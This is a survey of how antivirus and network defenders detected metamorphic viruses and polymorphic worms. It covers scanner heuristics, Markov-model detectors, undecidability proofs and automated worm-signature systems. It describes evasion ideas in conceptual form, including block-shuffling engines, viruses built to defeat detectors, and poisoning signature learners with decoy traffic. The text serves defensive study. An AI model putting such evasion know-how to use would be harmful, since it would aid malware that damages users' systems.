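Most earlier metamorphic viruses could only add instructions when they rewrote themselves, so each generation carried everything its predecessors had added and the virus kept growing. Simile avoided this by shrinking its code before expanding it.

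### What scanners could still rely on

According to Ször and Ferrie, a perfect detector would recover the virus's essential instructions from any infected file. Many products instead used shortcuts, which often produced too many false positives.

The simplest shortcut was to compare section sizes. A Windows program file records how much space each of its sections takes up on disk and how much it needs in memory. When Zmist infected a file in encrypted form, it enlarged the data section in memory by at least 32 kilobytes, to make room for the decrypted virus, but left its size on disk alone. A scanner could flag every file with such a difference. But harmless programs that are stored compressed and unpack themselves on starting can show the same difference, and the check would miss infections in which Zmist didn't encrypt itself. A scanner can also look for the marker that many viruses put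 in infected files to avoid infecting them twice. Zmist's marker was a letter Z at a fixed place in the file's header. Ször and Ferrie say that combining the two checks reduces the risk of false positives but never removes it.

Scanners can detect viruses that insert useless instructions by working on disassembled code. A plain byte search may find a pattern inside a longer instruction, much as a search for "hen" finds "when", so disassembly separates the instructions first. The scanner then passes them to a state machine, which tracks how much of an expected sequence has appeared. If a virus always executes A, B and C in that order, the machine advances a step at each one, ignores the useless instructions in between, and reports the virus at C. Win95/Puron was easy to detect this way because it kept the same core instructions in the same order and only inserted useless instructions and jumps.

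Virus Bulletin describes a stricter version of this method, in which the pattern contains the core sequence and a list of the useless instructions that the virus may insert. The scanner stops at any instruction that is in neither, so most clean files take little time. The pattern can also require two instructions to use the same register without specifying which one. This handles swapped registers more precisely than a wildcard, which would accept two unrelated registers. But the analyst has to know everything the engine can insert, because one omission could make the scanner give up on an infected file.

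Ször and Ferrie recommend negative patterns, also to save time. The scanner stops looking for a virus as soon as it finds something that no instance of that virus contains, much as the MtE detector checked for impossible instructions.

Emulation remained useful, but as a way to watch what the virus did. A virus can vary how it calculates a value, but when it calls the operating system, it has to supply the value the system requires. For example, whenever one class of the DOS virus ACG (Amazing Code Generator) called DOS, two registers always held the same values. A scanner could emulate the program, pause at each call and compare the registers with those values. A few matches identified the virus. Evol assembled its constants in memory just before it passed them to a system function, so a scanner could pause there and read them. Virus Bulletin prints fragments from two generations of Simile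 that look completely different, yet both build the name `kernel32.dll` and pass it to the same Windows function.

This kind of tracing required a more flexible emulator than many products had, and most antivirus programs sometimes missed ACG in Virus Bulletin's regular tests. Tracing also failed when the virus didn't run. Some copies of Simile read the processor's internal clock and, depending on one random bit of the result, either decrypted the virus or exited. If the program exited, the emulator detected nothing suspicious.

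Perriot, in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, proposed to normalise the code instead, with techniques that compilers use to make programs faster. Consider these instructions:

1. Put 3 in box B.
2. Put 99 in box C.
3. Add 4 to box B.
4. Copy box B into box A.
5. Ring the bell as many times as the number in box A.

Constant folding combines the 3 and the 4 into 7. Box A only copies box B, so copy propagation turns the last instruction into "ring the bell seven times". Nothing now uses the numbers in the boxes, so dead-code elimination removes the other four lines. A variant that reaches seven in another way shrinks to the same line. In Symantec's patent on the method, *Countering polymorphic malicious computer code through code optimization*, an ordinary detector then scans the simplified code. Perriot suggests doing this before emulation or instead of it, and names Zmist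 and Simile as targets.

Simile's engine contained its own shrinker, which gave defenders some help. Virus Bulletin lists dozens of the shrinker's rules, each of which replaces one to three instructions with a simpler equivalent. A scanner can apply the same rules to return the virus to something close to its original form. Virus Bulletin calls this the perfect solution for Simile but very hard to implement. The rules also cover only the substitutions this engine makes, and the theory of computation shows that no method can recognise every pair of programs that do the same thing.

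A scanner might also recognise the engine by its statistical habits. Virus Bulletin's *Metamorphic authorship recognition using Markov models* (2008) counts how often each instruction occurs in a program and compares the counts with what a known engine would produce. Let *v*₀ be the instruction frequencies of the original virus and *M* a table of the probabilities with which the engine turns each instruction into each other one. If the engine only makes one-for-one substitutions, the expected frequencies after *k* generations are

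*v*ₖ = *v*₀*M*^*k*.

Suppose that instructions P and Q are interchangeable, and that in each generation the engine turns 20 percent of the P's into Q's and 10 percent of the Q's into P's. A virus that starts with 100 P's will have on average 80 after one generation and 66 after two, and will eventually settle at about 33 P's and 67 Q's. The order of the instructions doesn't affect this ratio. The ratio is only an average, so a short virus may deviate from it. A harmless program may also match it by chance.

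Ször and Ferrie write that adding detection for a single virus could easily slow a scanner by 5 to 15 percent, even if the virus existed only in researchers' collections. Ten such viruses, each adding 10 percent, would double the scan time.

### How different the variants were

Few people had measured how much metamorphic code varied. *Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses* (Wong, 2006) measured this for viruses made with four construction kits, which are programs that let people create viruses without writing the code themselves. Unlike Zmist or Simile, these kits stay with the person who runs them and vary the viruses before release. They are still a fair test of detection, because a scanner still has to recognize code that has the same function but a different form.

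Wong's similarity measure compares two programs by their sequences of operations, called opcodes, and ignores registers and numbers. It takes every three consecutive opcodes in one program and looks for the same three, in any order, in the other. Short runs of matches are probably accidental, so it counts only those longer than five. It calculates what share of each program the remaining matches cover and averages the two shares. If they cover 30 percent of one program and 20 percent of the other, the similarity is 25 percent.

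| Files | Number | Lowest similarity | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGVCK viruses | 20 | 1.5% | 21.0% | 10.1% |
| G2 viruses | 10 | 62.8% | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| VCL32 viruses | 10 | 34.4% | 92.9% | 60.6% |
| MPCGEN viruses | 5 | 45.0% | 96.6% | 62.7% |
| Ordinary programs | 20 | 13.6% | 93.4% | 34.7% |

Viruses from three of the kits resembled each other more than unrelated ordinary programs did. In typical pairs from G2 and VCL32, the matching opcodes were in the same positions. Only NGVCK, the Next Generation Virus Creation Kit, produced viruses that resembled each other less than ordinary programs did.

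Stamp and Wong (2006), in *Hunting for Metamorphic Engines*, ran three commercial scanners, eTrust, avast! and AVG, on 37 files from the four kits. eTrust and avast! each detected the 17 files from G2 and MPCGEN. AVG detected those and the ten from VCL32, for a total of 27. No scanner detected any of the ten NGVCK viruses.

Wong also tested a detector that recognised NGVCK viruses as a family. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats a program's opcodes as the output of a process that moves between a few unseen states. One set of probabilities describes how the process moves from state to state, and another describes which opcodes it produces in each state. Training adjusts both sets until the known viruses become as probable as possible. The detector then gives each new program the score

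(1/*T*) log *P*(*O* | *λ*),

where *O* is the program's sequence of *T* opcodes and *λ* is the trained model. Dividing by *T* prevents long programs from scoring lower just because they are long. A program that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a member of the family.

Wong generated 200 NGVCK viruses and built 25 models, one for each combination of five divisions of the data and five numbers of hidden states. Each model was trained on 160 of the viruses and tested on the other 40, along with a comparison set of 40 ordinary programs and 25 viruses from the other kits. Seven models separated the NGVCK viruses perfectly from everything else. With a single threshold for all 25, every model detected at least 90 percent of the NGVCK viruses, and 17 detected all of them. The models misclassified between 0 and 7.7 percent of the comparison set as NGVCK viruses. For one model, raising the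 threshold slightly eliminated its two false positives but increased the number of missed viruses from one to four.

According to Stamp and Wong, the models distinguished all the ordinary programs from the NGVCK viruses, and only the VCL32 viruses came close to being mistaken for them. Mistaking one virus for another is much less of a problem than flagging a clean program. But 40 clean programs are too few to show that the method would be usable. Even if they were a random sample of the programs people run, zero false positives in 40 would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false positive rate of about 7 percent, or about 70 false alarms on a machine with 1,000 programs. The 40 programs all came from Cygwin, a single package of Unix tools for Windows, so they weren't a random sample.

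Stamp and Wong found that a much simpler detector did just as well. It compared 105 files with one NGVCK virus, using the similarity measure, and identified every member of the family without a false positive. NGVCK viruses had little in common with each other and almost nothing in common with ordinary programs. Of 400 comparisons between the two groups, 392 gave a similarity of zero and the highest was 1.2 percent. The margin was thin, since the least similar pair of NGVCK viruses scored only 1.5 percent, and some VCL32 viruses scored up to 5.5 percent against NGVCK ones. Still, Stamp and Wong concluded that the kit had made its viruses "too different" from normal software. NGVCK made its variants differ from one another, but to avoid detection they would also have had to resemble harmless programs.

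Ferrie similarly observed that the engines of later metamorphic viruses add so much "noise" that the code rarely looks like that of a regular program. A scanner can therefore examine files containing such code more thoroughly, and because users seldom have such files, the extra time hardly affects them.

### Why few metamorphic viruses spread

Ször and Ferrie expected metamorphic code to become a serious problem once it reached worms and company networks. They pointed to Hybris, a worm that could download new modules, including one for metamorphic infection, although nobody had yet found that module outside tests. Simile, the most advanced virus of its kind in 2002, caused what Perriot and colleagues describe as a minor outbreak at some large companies in Spain. A later variant could infect both Windows and Linux, but HITB's *Linux.Simile* (2002) reports that Symantec had not received it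 from any customer by June.

One reason is that the engines were very hard to get right. In tests, Simile sometimes generated garbage or destroyed the files it was supposed to infect, which Perriot and colleagues attribute to its extreme complexity. Its author put far more work into the engine than into spreading the virus. Simile replicated in a fairly basic way and was designed to skip half of the files it found.

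The rewriting also made some viruses conspicuous. JS/Transcript, a metamorphic virus written in JavaScript that Ferrie analysed, could take more than five minutes to produce a new version of itself, and the program the user had tried to start didn't run until the virus had finished. Even the smallest infected files were probably larger than one megabyte.

People who wanted their creations to spread had an easier option in mass-mailing worms, which sent themselves by email. In November 2001, one such worm, SirCam, accounted for 73 percent of the incidents in the prevalence table published by Virus Bulletin (2002), with 17,844 reports. Another, BadTrans, came second with almost 10 percent. Ször and Ferrie note that making a new mass-mailing worm took little skill, because people could cut and paste from source code already in circulation. A metamorphic engine would have taken months of work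 and would not have helped the worm reach more people.

Defenders could undo that work quickly. Ferrie writes that researchers had detected the existing metamorphic viruses within days, and asks why virus writers bothered. But he counts from when someone sets aside time to write the detection, which can be years after the release of a virus that hardly anyone encounters. The version of NGVCK that defeated three commercial scanners in 2006 had been available since June 2001.

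## What theory proves about detecting a program that mutates

Analysts could detect the known metamorphic viruses after studying them, but someone might still write a virus that no analysis could catch. Theorists began studying this possibility in the 1980s. They proved that no program can detect all viruses without error, and that a perfect detector for even one known virus may be impossible or too slow to use. The proofs place much weaker limits on detectors that are allowed some mistakes.

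### A virus that runs its own detector

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can alter other programs so that they contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself". This definition requires copying but not damage, and it already allows for mutation.

The argument against a perfect detector appears in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. Suppose that someone has written a detector *D* that examines any program and always correctly returns "virus" or "not a virus". A virus writer could then put a copy of *D* into a new program, CV, which does the following:

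1. Run *D* on CV itself.
2. If *D* returns "not a virus", infect another program.
3. If *D* returns "virus", infect nothing.

If *D* returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If *D* returns "not a virus", CV infects another program, so it is a virus. *D* is wrong either way, so a perfect *D* can't exist. Like Turing's halting problem, virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it correctly in every case.

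Selçuk, Orhan and Batur report in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that Steinparz pointed out a small gap in the argument in 1991: *D* might itself be a virus. CV would then infect something by running *D*, so "virus" would be the right answer. But Cohen had already published a more formal proof in 1989, which showed that a perfect detector could be used to solve the halting problem.

Cohen used a similar contradiction to show that no program can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Suppose variants P1 and P2 each run such a test on the pair. If the test returns "equivalent", P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they differ. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. A scanner that reduces variants to a standard form therefore can't succeed with every pair.

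He argued that watching a program's behaviour wouldn't solve the problem either. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, but it copies itself only when it receives a particular input. The detector would have to recognise that input by its appearance, which is the same problem as recognising a virus by its appearance.

Cohen's argument shows that every detector misclassifies some program, but not that any single program is misclassified by every detector. Cohen didn't believe such a program existed. His sample virus put `1234567` on the first line of each infected file, so a user could check for that line and refuse to run any file that began with it. If the attacker changed the line to `123456`, the user would need a new check. Cohen concluded that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected".

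### One virus that has no perfect detector

David Chess and Steve White of IBM showed in 2000 that this conclusion was wrong if detection has to be free of errors. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post by Juan Tapiador, describes their virus, W. It contains a replaceable subroutine *Q*, and each copy of W does the following:

1. Run *Q* on this copy.
2. If *Q* returns "true", stop.
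3. If *Q* returns "false", replace *Q* with a random program and spread.

In the first copy, *Q* always returns "false", so the virus spreads. Suppose an analyst writes a detector *C* for W alone. Because *Q* can become any program, one possible copy of W has *C* as its *Q*. If *C* flags that copy, the copy stops without spreading, so it isn't a virus and *C* has produced a false positive. If *C* doesn't flag the copy, the copy spreads, so *C* has missed a virus.

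Unlike CV, which was written to defeat one particular detector, W exists before anyone writes a detector for it. Even an analyst who has a sample of W and understands it completely can't write a detector for it that makes no mistakes. So Stolz's plan for proving a scanner reliable can't yield an error-free detector for every virus.

Chess and White also considered a looser definition of detection. The detector still has to flag every program infected with W and clear every uninfected program, but it may give either answer for a program infected with some other virus. The looser definition doesn't help, because the copy that *C* wrongly flags never spreads, so it is an uninfected program that the detector has to clear.

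Chess and White thought the main practical effect of their result was to dispel the belief that once analysts have a virus, they can always detect it without false positives. The troublesome copy would be extraordinarily rare. If *Q* consisted of random bytes, it would have a 1 in 256^1000 chance of reproducing a particular 1,000-byte detector, or about 1 in 10^2408. A scanner could also flag every program that contains the fixed steps of W. Its false positives would be copies of W that happen not to spread, and few users would object to losing those. Virus writers were still interested in the subject. Ferrie and Ször (2001) noted with some concern in *Zmist Opportunities* that Zombie, who wrote Zmist, had released an article titled "Undetectable Virus Technology" early that year.

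### How a detector could solve logic puzzles

Even where a correct answer is possible, it may take too long to compute. A good search algorithm can find a fixed string of *M* bytes in a program of *N* bytes in at most *N* + *M* steps. Recognising the variants of one known virus is harder, even when the virus has a bounded length. In 2003 Spinellis proved that a detector that did this quickly and with perfect reliability could also solve Boolean satisfiability.

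Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with *N* variables has 2^*N* possible assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that also appear hard.

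Spinellis represents his virus as three items, (*f*, *s*, *c*). The function *f* produces the next generation, *s* records whether any assignment tried so far has satisfied the formula, and *c* is a counter. The binary digits of *c* supply the assignment to try next: the last digit gives the value of *x*₀ and the one before it gives *x*₁. If *S*(*c*) is the value of the formula for that assignment, one generation of the virus turns

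(*f*, *s*, *c*) into (*f*, *s* or *S*(*c*), *c* + 1).

The counter stops at 2^*N*, when the virus has tried every assignment. Spinellis works through the formula

(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀,

starting from (*f*, false, 0).

| Generation | *c* before | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | New virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | false | false | false | (*f*, false, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | true | false | false | (*f*, false, 2) |
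| 3 | 2 | false | true | true | (*f*, true, 3) |
| 4 | 3 | true | true | false | (*f*, true, 4) |

The third generation finds an assignment that works, and *s* stays true from then on. Suppose a detector has to decide whether the program (*f*, true, 4) is a variant of (*f*, false, 0). The correct answer is yes, which shows that the formula is satisfiable. If the formula had also ended with "and not *x*₁", no assignment would have worked and the fourth generation would have been (*f*, false, 4). The program (*f*, true, 4) would still look like a variant, but the virus could never produce it, so a perfect detector would have to answer no.

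With two variables, the detector can follow the virus for four generations. With 100 variables, following it would take about 1.3 × 10^30 generations, or 40 trillion years at a billion generations per second. But the virus would need just as many generations to produce the copy in question, so nobody would ever encounter it.

The virus is also easy to detect if some errors are acceptable, because *f* is the same in every generation. Spinellis describes a detector that flags every triple containing this *f*, whatever the other two items are, in time proportional to the length of the file. It would wrongly flag (*f*, true, 4) in the unsatisfiable case, but Spinellis expects users to tolerate this because harmless programs rarely match the pattern of a known virus. His proof is therefore about how hard it is to tell real descendants of a virus from programs that merely look like them.

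### Building the engine from the proof

Spinellis's virus changes only its data. *Code obfuscation techniques for metamorphic viruses* (Borello and Mé, 2008) extends his result to viruses that rewrite their code. The engine it considers cuts a program into blocks, shuffles them and ends each block with a choice between two places to continue. On the notepad of fax instructions, a block might end with "If the number you wrote down earlier is even, go to line 40; otherwise, go to line 12". Restoring the original order without carrying out the instructions requires working out which way each choice will go.

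Borello and Mé proved that deciding whether one program is a correctly connected rearrangement of another is NP-complete, even under the assumption that every path through the program can be executed. This simplification is common in static analysis, which examines code without running it. They acknowledged that the result seems far removed from real detection, where some false positives are acceptable, but believed it could lead to viruses that defeat recent detection methods.

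In *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, Venkatachalam and Stamp built and tested such an engine. In a typical experiment, they made 200 variants of a virus from the NGVCK kit. Products from McAfee and Avast detected the original but not the variants. The researchers then trained hidden Markov models on the variants' opcodes, as Wong had done with NGVCK viruses. They trained each model on 160 variants and used it to score the other 40 and 40 ordinary programs. In every case, some threshold separated the two groups without error. The ordinary programs again came from Cygwin, so the false positive rate in everyday use remains uncertain.

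Venkatachalam and Stamp explain that Borello and Mé's formal definition of static detection, the kind of detection that was supposed to be intractable, is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the term. Under that definition, a detector has to establish that a program is an exact rearrangement of the virus. Most people would call the Markov model's method static because it never ran a variant, but the model only had to measure how closely a program's instructions resembled those of other variants from the same engine. Shuffling blocks of about six instructions left much of that resemblance intact.

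Filiol's *Metamorphism, Formal Grammars and Undecidable Code Mutation* treats a mutation engine as a grammar and its variants as the sentences that the grammar allows. In one example, `x` and `y` are the working instructions of a decryptor, and `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` are useless ones. Every variant contains an `x` and later a `y`, with any number of useless instructions before, between and after them. `adcbxaddbydab` is therefore a variant, but `abcddxd` is not. A simple state machine can check this in one pass. Filiol says that nearly all known polymorphic engines had grammars of this simplest class, which is why scanners could detect them. For some more general grammars, no algorithm can always tell whether a program is a variant. Filiol thought defenders had been lucky that virus writers neglected these grammars.

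### Programs with limited time and memory

Undecidability proofs assume that programs can use unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) examines what changes when both are realistically limited. It studies unpacking, in which a program decrypts or decompresses hidden code and then executes it, as polymorphic viruses do. The paper defines a program as unpacking if it executes anything outside its original instructions or overwrites one of them.

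Detecting this behaviour is undecidable if memory is unlimited, but an algorithm can always find the answer if memory is limited. For example, a machine with ten bits of memory in total has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. If it has no further input to read and has run for more than 1,024 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so any code it hasn't unpacked by then will never appear. A real computer has so many states that Bueno and colleagues estimate the algorithm would take many orders of magnitude longer than the lifetime of the universe.

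Limiting the number of steps is more useful. To find out whether a program unpacks within *t* steps on a given input, an analyst can run it for *t* steps. The limit also removes the contradiction in Cohen's argument. Suppose *D* simulates a program for *t* steps and reports whether it infects anything in that time. CV has to run *D* first, which takes at least *t* steps, so it can't infect anything within the limit and "no" is correct. CV may still infect another program right after that, much as some viruses outlasted an emulator.

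The problem becomes NP-complete when the input is unknown. Bueno and colleagues prove this with a program that reads a list of true and false values and unpacks only if they satisfy a given formula. Nachenberg imagined a virus that waited for the user to press a certain key, which is an easy case because a scanner could try every key. If a program waits for a particular sequence of 100 bits, there are 2^100 inputs to try.

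Bueno and colleagues are encouraged by progress in hardware verification, where engineers check whether a circuit can ever reach a faulty state. Many of these problems are NP-complete too, yet checking programs went from handling circuits with about 16 one-bit memory cells in the early 1980s to circuits with around 5,000. One intermediate technique handled several hundred cells by searching only for faults that occur within about ten steps. But circuit designers want the check to succeed, whereas a malware author can deliberately choose a program that is hard to analyse. The results also don't cover malware that translates its code for an invented processor and carries an interpreter to run it. Harmless compressed programs also unpack themselves, so even a perfect unpacking detector would not by itself identify malware.

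### Detectors that are allowed to be wrong

A practical detector can also leave some cases undecided. Christodorescu and colleagues built a tool in 2005 that looked for templates of malicious behaviour, such as a decryption loop or sending mass email. Matching such templates is undecidable in general, so the tool returned either "yes" or "don't know". Selçuk and colleagues report that it detected all 14 variants of the email worms Netsky and Bagle in the test. It missed all seven variants of a third worm, Sober, because the prototype couldn't match calls to a Visual Basic library. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless programs, though it couldn't disassemble 2.22 percent of them.

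How well this works depends on how much malware differs from other programs. Spinellis left open whether metamorphic viruses could become so variable that a scanner would have to either flag many legitimate files or miss real viruses. A partial answer soon came for the hidden Markov models. According to Venkatachalam and Stamp, Lin and Stamp demonstrated a practical generator whose viruses evaded both signatures and these models. Neither side had the decisive advantage that the theorems might suggest.

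Cohen had proposed in 1984 that defenders accept both false alarms and missed viruses. A system could watch for events that are rare in normal use and report them once they passed a threshold. He expected attackers who knew the threshold to stay below it, but their viruses would then have to infect programs less often, so the detector could slow a virus's spread even if it never caught it.

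## Network worms and signatures written by machine

A new virus usually took months to become common, which gave analysts time to write a signature, but a network worm could spread in minutes. These worms exploit a flaw in software that accepts connections, such as a web server, to take over a machine, then send themselves to others without anyone opening a file. In 2001, Code Red took more than 14 hours to infect the machines vulnerable to it. About 18 months later, Slammer took less than ten minutes, as Singh, Estan and colleagues report in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004).

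Writing a signature by hand took hours or days. Singh and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a signature could contain a worm like Code Red if it was ready within an hour, but that a worm like Slammer required one in well under five minutes, perhaps in 60 seconds. Blocking infected machines by their addresses was a poor substitute because defenders would have had to block each machine before it infected the next, whereas a single signature could stop every copy.

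### Finding strings that repeat

EarlyBird, the system that Singh and colleagues built, relies on the fact that a spreading worm sends the same content from many machines to many others, which is rare in ordinary traffic. It works as follows:

1. Take every 40-byte string in each packet, starting at each byte in turn, and reduce it to a short number.
2. Count how often each number occurs within 60 seconds, and ignore those that stay below a threshold of three.
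3. For the remaining strings, record how many different machines sent and received them.
4. When a string reaches 30 senders and 30 recipients, issue it as a signature unless it is on a list of known harmless strings.

Higher thresholds reduce false positives but slow detection. In one recording, more than 1,000 strings had at least two senders and two recipients after ten minutes, but only five or six reached 30 of each. Two of those belonged to live worms, and the list of harmless strings removed the rest. EarlyBird detected Slammer within one second with the lower threshold and within five with the higher one.

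EarlyBird monitored about 5,000 computers at the University of California, San Diego, for eight months. It detected every worm outbreak that public security mailing lists reported in that time, some hours or days before anyone published a signature. Singh and colleagues also compared its results on recorded traffic with more than 340 existing worm signatures and found that it had missed none, though they acknowledge they couldn't rule out misses on a live network. Most false positives came from standard message headers. There were over 2,000 of these, but they were easy to exclude. Spam and popular BitTorrent files were harder to exclude. BitTorrent users pass files to each other in pieces, much as a worm spreads.

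The system depended on worms having a fairly long invariant. To keep up with the traffic, it processed only one in 64 of the possible strings, selected by their numbers so that a given string was either always included or always left out. A stretch of *L* constant bytes contains *L* − 39 strings of 40 bytes, so the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is about

1 − (63/64)^(*L* − 39).

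This is over 99 percent for 400 constant bytes, about 62 percent for 100 and less than 2 percent for 40. Existing worms were easy to detect because most sent the same program every time.

*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) selects suspicious traffic before counting repeated content. Many worms looked for victims by trying addresses at random, so they often tried to connect to machines that didn't exist. Autograph treats a source with several such failures as suspicious and examines only that source's successful connections. It cuts their contents into blocks and issues the most common block as a signature. Then it sets aside the connections containing that block and repeats the process until the signatures cover a chosen share of the suspicious traffic.

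Autograph ends a block wherever a short run of bytes in the content meets a fixed condition, so a worm can't disrupt all the blocks by inserting a byte. Similarly, adding a letter to the front of a sentence changes every block if the blocks are four letters long, but only the first if the blocks end at spaces.

Kim and Karp tested Autograph on a day of web traffic at a research institute in Berkeley, with about 102,000 connections, 1,396 of them from worms. When they set the required coverage between 90 and 94.8 percent, the signatures matched all the worm connections and no others. Above 94.8 percent, Autograph began to make signatures from the roughly 5 percent of suspicious connections that were harmless. They tested the signatures on the same day's traffic that had produced them, which makes the result less impressive. Kim and Karp call it a very preliminary validation and don't expect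 the same settings to work elsewhere.

They also made an artificial worm from Code Red II by randomising everything except a standard web command and a 56-byte sequence that triggered the flaw. Autograph could still find a signature if the blocks were small, but small blocks were more likely to match harmless traffic. It also couldn't detect worms that spread by email, or Slammer, which didn't use the kind of connection Autograph monitored.

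### Combining short fragments

*Polygraph* (Newsome et al., 2005) addressed worms whose copies shared several short byte sequences rather than one long one. An attack usually has to follow a format that the target program accepts, and it often has to contain a particular memory address to take control. Parts of a poorly disguised decryptor may also stay constant.

Suppose three copies of a worm contain `GET q7 DOCK 5 zzk END`, `GET m DOCK 5 p4 END` and `GET 88r DOCK 5 w END`. The fragments `GET`, `DOCK 5` and `END` might each be too common to use alone, but a signature can require all three. If each occurred independently in one of every 100 harmless messages, only one in a million would contain all three. In practice the rate of false matches is higher, because fragments that belong to the message format also occur together in harmless messages.

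Newsome and colleagues report low rates of missed worms and false positives for a range of polymorphic worms. Hamsa (2006) used the same kind of invariant and was designed to run faster and tolerate more harmless traffic among its samples. But in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues found that both systems rely on an assumption that some vulnerabilities don't satisfy. Both systems also needed several copies of a worm to find what the copies shared, so they couldn't stop an attack aimed at a single target.

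### Teaching the learner the wrong pattern

A worm's author could also interfere with the samples. Polygraph and Hamsa relied on another program to separate suspicious from harmless traffic, and that program made mistakes. Accidental mistakes did little damage as long as the misclassified connections had little in common, which is what Kim and Karp found in their data. But an adversary who knew how the learner worked could plant connections that shared features.

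Suppose infected machines send a harmless decoy with every attack, and the decoys look suspicious enough to enter the sample. Out of 100 suspicious connections, 50 are now attacks and 50 are decoys. If the learner requires a fragment to appear in 90 of them, it can use only fragments that occur in both attacks and decoys. The adversary can make sure these fragments come from ordinary traffic, so the resulting signature blocks legitimate users. With a lower threshold, the learner may select fragments that occur only in decoys and miss the worm. Perdisci and colleagues described attacks with planted noise in 2006, and Newsome, who had helped design Polygraph, examined malicious training in *Paragraph* the same year.

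Kephart's procedure for viruses was less exposed to this problem because a technician infected the decoy programs on an isolated machine. EarlyBird, Autograph and their successors had to learn from whatever traffic arrived over the network. This gave them the speed they needed, but it also let attackers supply some of the data they learned from.

### Measuring how much the code could vary

Song, Locasto and colleagues, in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), asked whether signatures could keep up with mutation engines. Shellcode is the machine code that an attack injects into the program it exploits. Like a polymorphic virus, it can be encrypted except for a decryptor, which is typically 30 to 50 bytes long. Song and colleagues generated 10,000 decryptors with each of six engines and measured how much the decryptors differed.

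They treated a decryptor of *n* bytes as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, so that an engine's output forms a cloud of points. The engine's variation strength is the average spread of the cloud along its *n* main axes,

(1/*n*) (√*λ*₁ + √*λ*₂ + … + √*λ*ₙ),

where the *λ*s are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describes how the bytes vary together. For uniformly random bytes this comes to about 74.

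An engine could score high on the first measure just by shifting the same code a few bytes. Song and colleagues therefore added a second measure, propagation strength, the average distance between two decryptors after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They reduced this distance in proportion to the number of bytes that never changed. The final score is the product of the two strengths, divided by the product for random bytes. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) published slightly higher scores in a longer paper with the same title.

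| Engine | Variation strength | Score, 2007 | Score, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMmutate | 68.76 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| CLET | 53.00 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Shikata Ga Nai | 53.24 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Jumpcall Additive | 44.62 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Fnstenv Mov | 15.70 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Call4dword | 14.62 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Random bytes | 73.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score does not reliably predict whether a signature will work. CLET ranked second, but every decryptor it produced contained the same nine-byte string, so one signature could detect them all. ADMmutate left only four constant bytes, too few to search for in the terabyte or more of traffic that EarlyBird examined each day.

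But the constant fragments differed from engine to engine, so a signature for CLET was no help against the others. To find out whether decryptors in general had anything in common, Song and colleagues searched for ten-byte strings that would modify nearby memory when executed, as a decryptor does. They started with about 45,000 strings from existing engines, altered and recombined them, ran the results in an emulator and kept those that worked. After several weeks they had about two million, and the search showed no sign of slowing. On average, all byte values were almost equally frequent, and the three-byte sequences were spread over the whole range of possibilities.

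They concluded that modelling this class of code, with signatures or with statistics, was "likely intractable" by known methods. Covering every possible 30-byte decryptor could take about 2^240 signatures. That number assumes that almost any string could be a decryptor and that each would need its own signature, but the search doesn't establish either assumption. Two million strings are fewer than two in every billion billion of the 2^80 possible ones, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a complete decryptor is more constrained than their ten-byte strings. Some of the variety may also be superficial. If four of the ten bytes had no effect, varying them would produce 4.3 billion forms that a single signature with wildcards could match.

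The evidence against a universal signature for decryptors is more convincing than the evidence against signatures for particular engines. Song and colleagues expected signatures to remain useful in the short term. They recommended modelling normal traffic instead, but also demonstrated shellcode that imitated its statistics. They noted that on a fast network, even a false positive rate of 0.1 percent could produce hundreds of alerts a second.

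### Filtering by the flaw

However much a worm varies its code, it still has to trigger the flaw that lets it in. A vulnerable program might be like a clerk who copies names into a box with room for ten letters and, if a name is longer, keeps writing over the instructions below. An attacker can put anything in the extra letters, but the attack only works if the name is longer than ten letters. A filter that rejects longer names will therefore stop all such attacks without having to recognise any particular one.

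A vulnerability signature describes the conditions needed to exploit a flaw instead of the attack's code. For Slammer, Singh and colleagues suggest matching all traffic of a certain type to port 1434 that is longer than 100 bytes. Shield, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2004, applied such filters on the computers it protected. Defenders could install these filters before any worm existed. They could have done so for Kibvu.B, a worm that EarlyBird detected, because the vulnerability it exploited was already two years old.

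In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) set out to generate signatures from the vulnerable program and a sample attack. They define the ideal signature as one that matches every input that exploits the flaw and no others. It would catch every working variant, since a variant must exploit the flaw to work. It would also avoid the problem of planted noise, because it depends on what the program does with an input, not on how often a string appears in traffic.

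A practical filter may only approximate this ideal. The rule for Slammer would also block harmless messages longer than 100 bytes, and Singh and colleagues considered how to balance precision, complexity and false positives an open question. Vulnerability signatures also don't protect against a worm that uses an undiscovered flaw, or against an email worm that persuades people to open an attachment.

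### Running network traffic as code

*Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2006) describes a detector that treats incoming network data as a possible program and runs it in an emulator, as antivirus scanners did with suspect files. The detector doesn't need to know which flaw an attack exploits. Examining the code without running it would be less reliable, because a decryptor can replace its own instructions while it runs.

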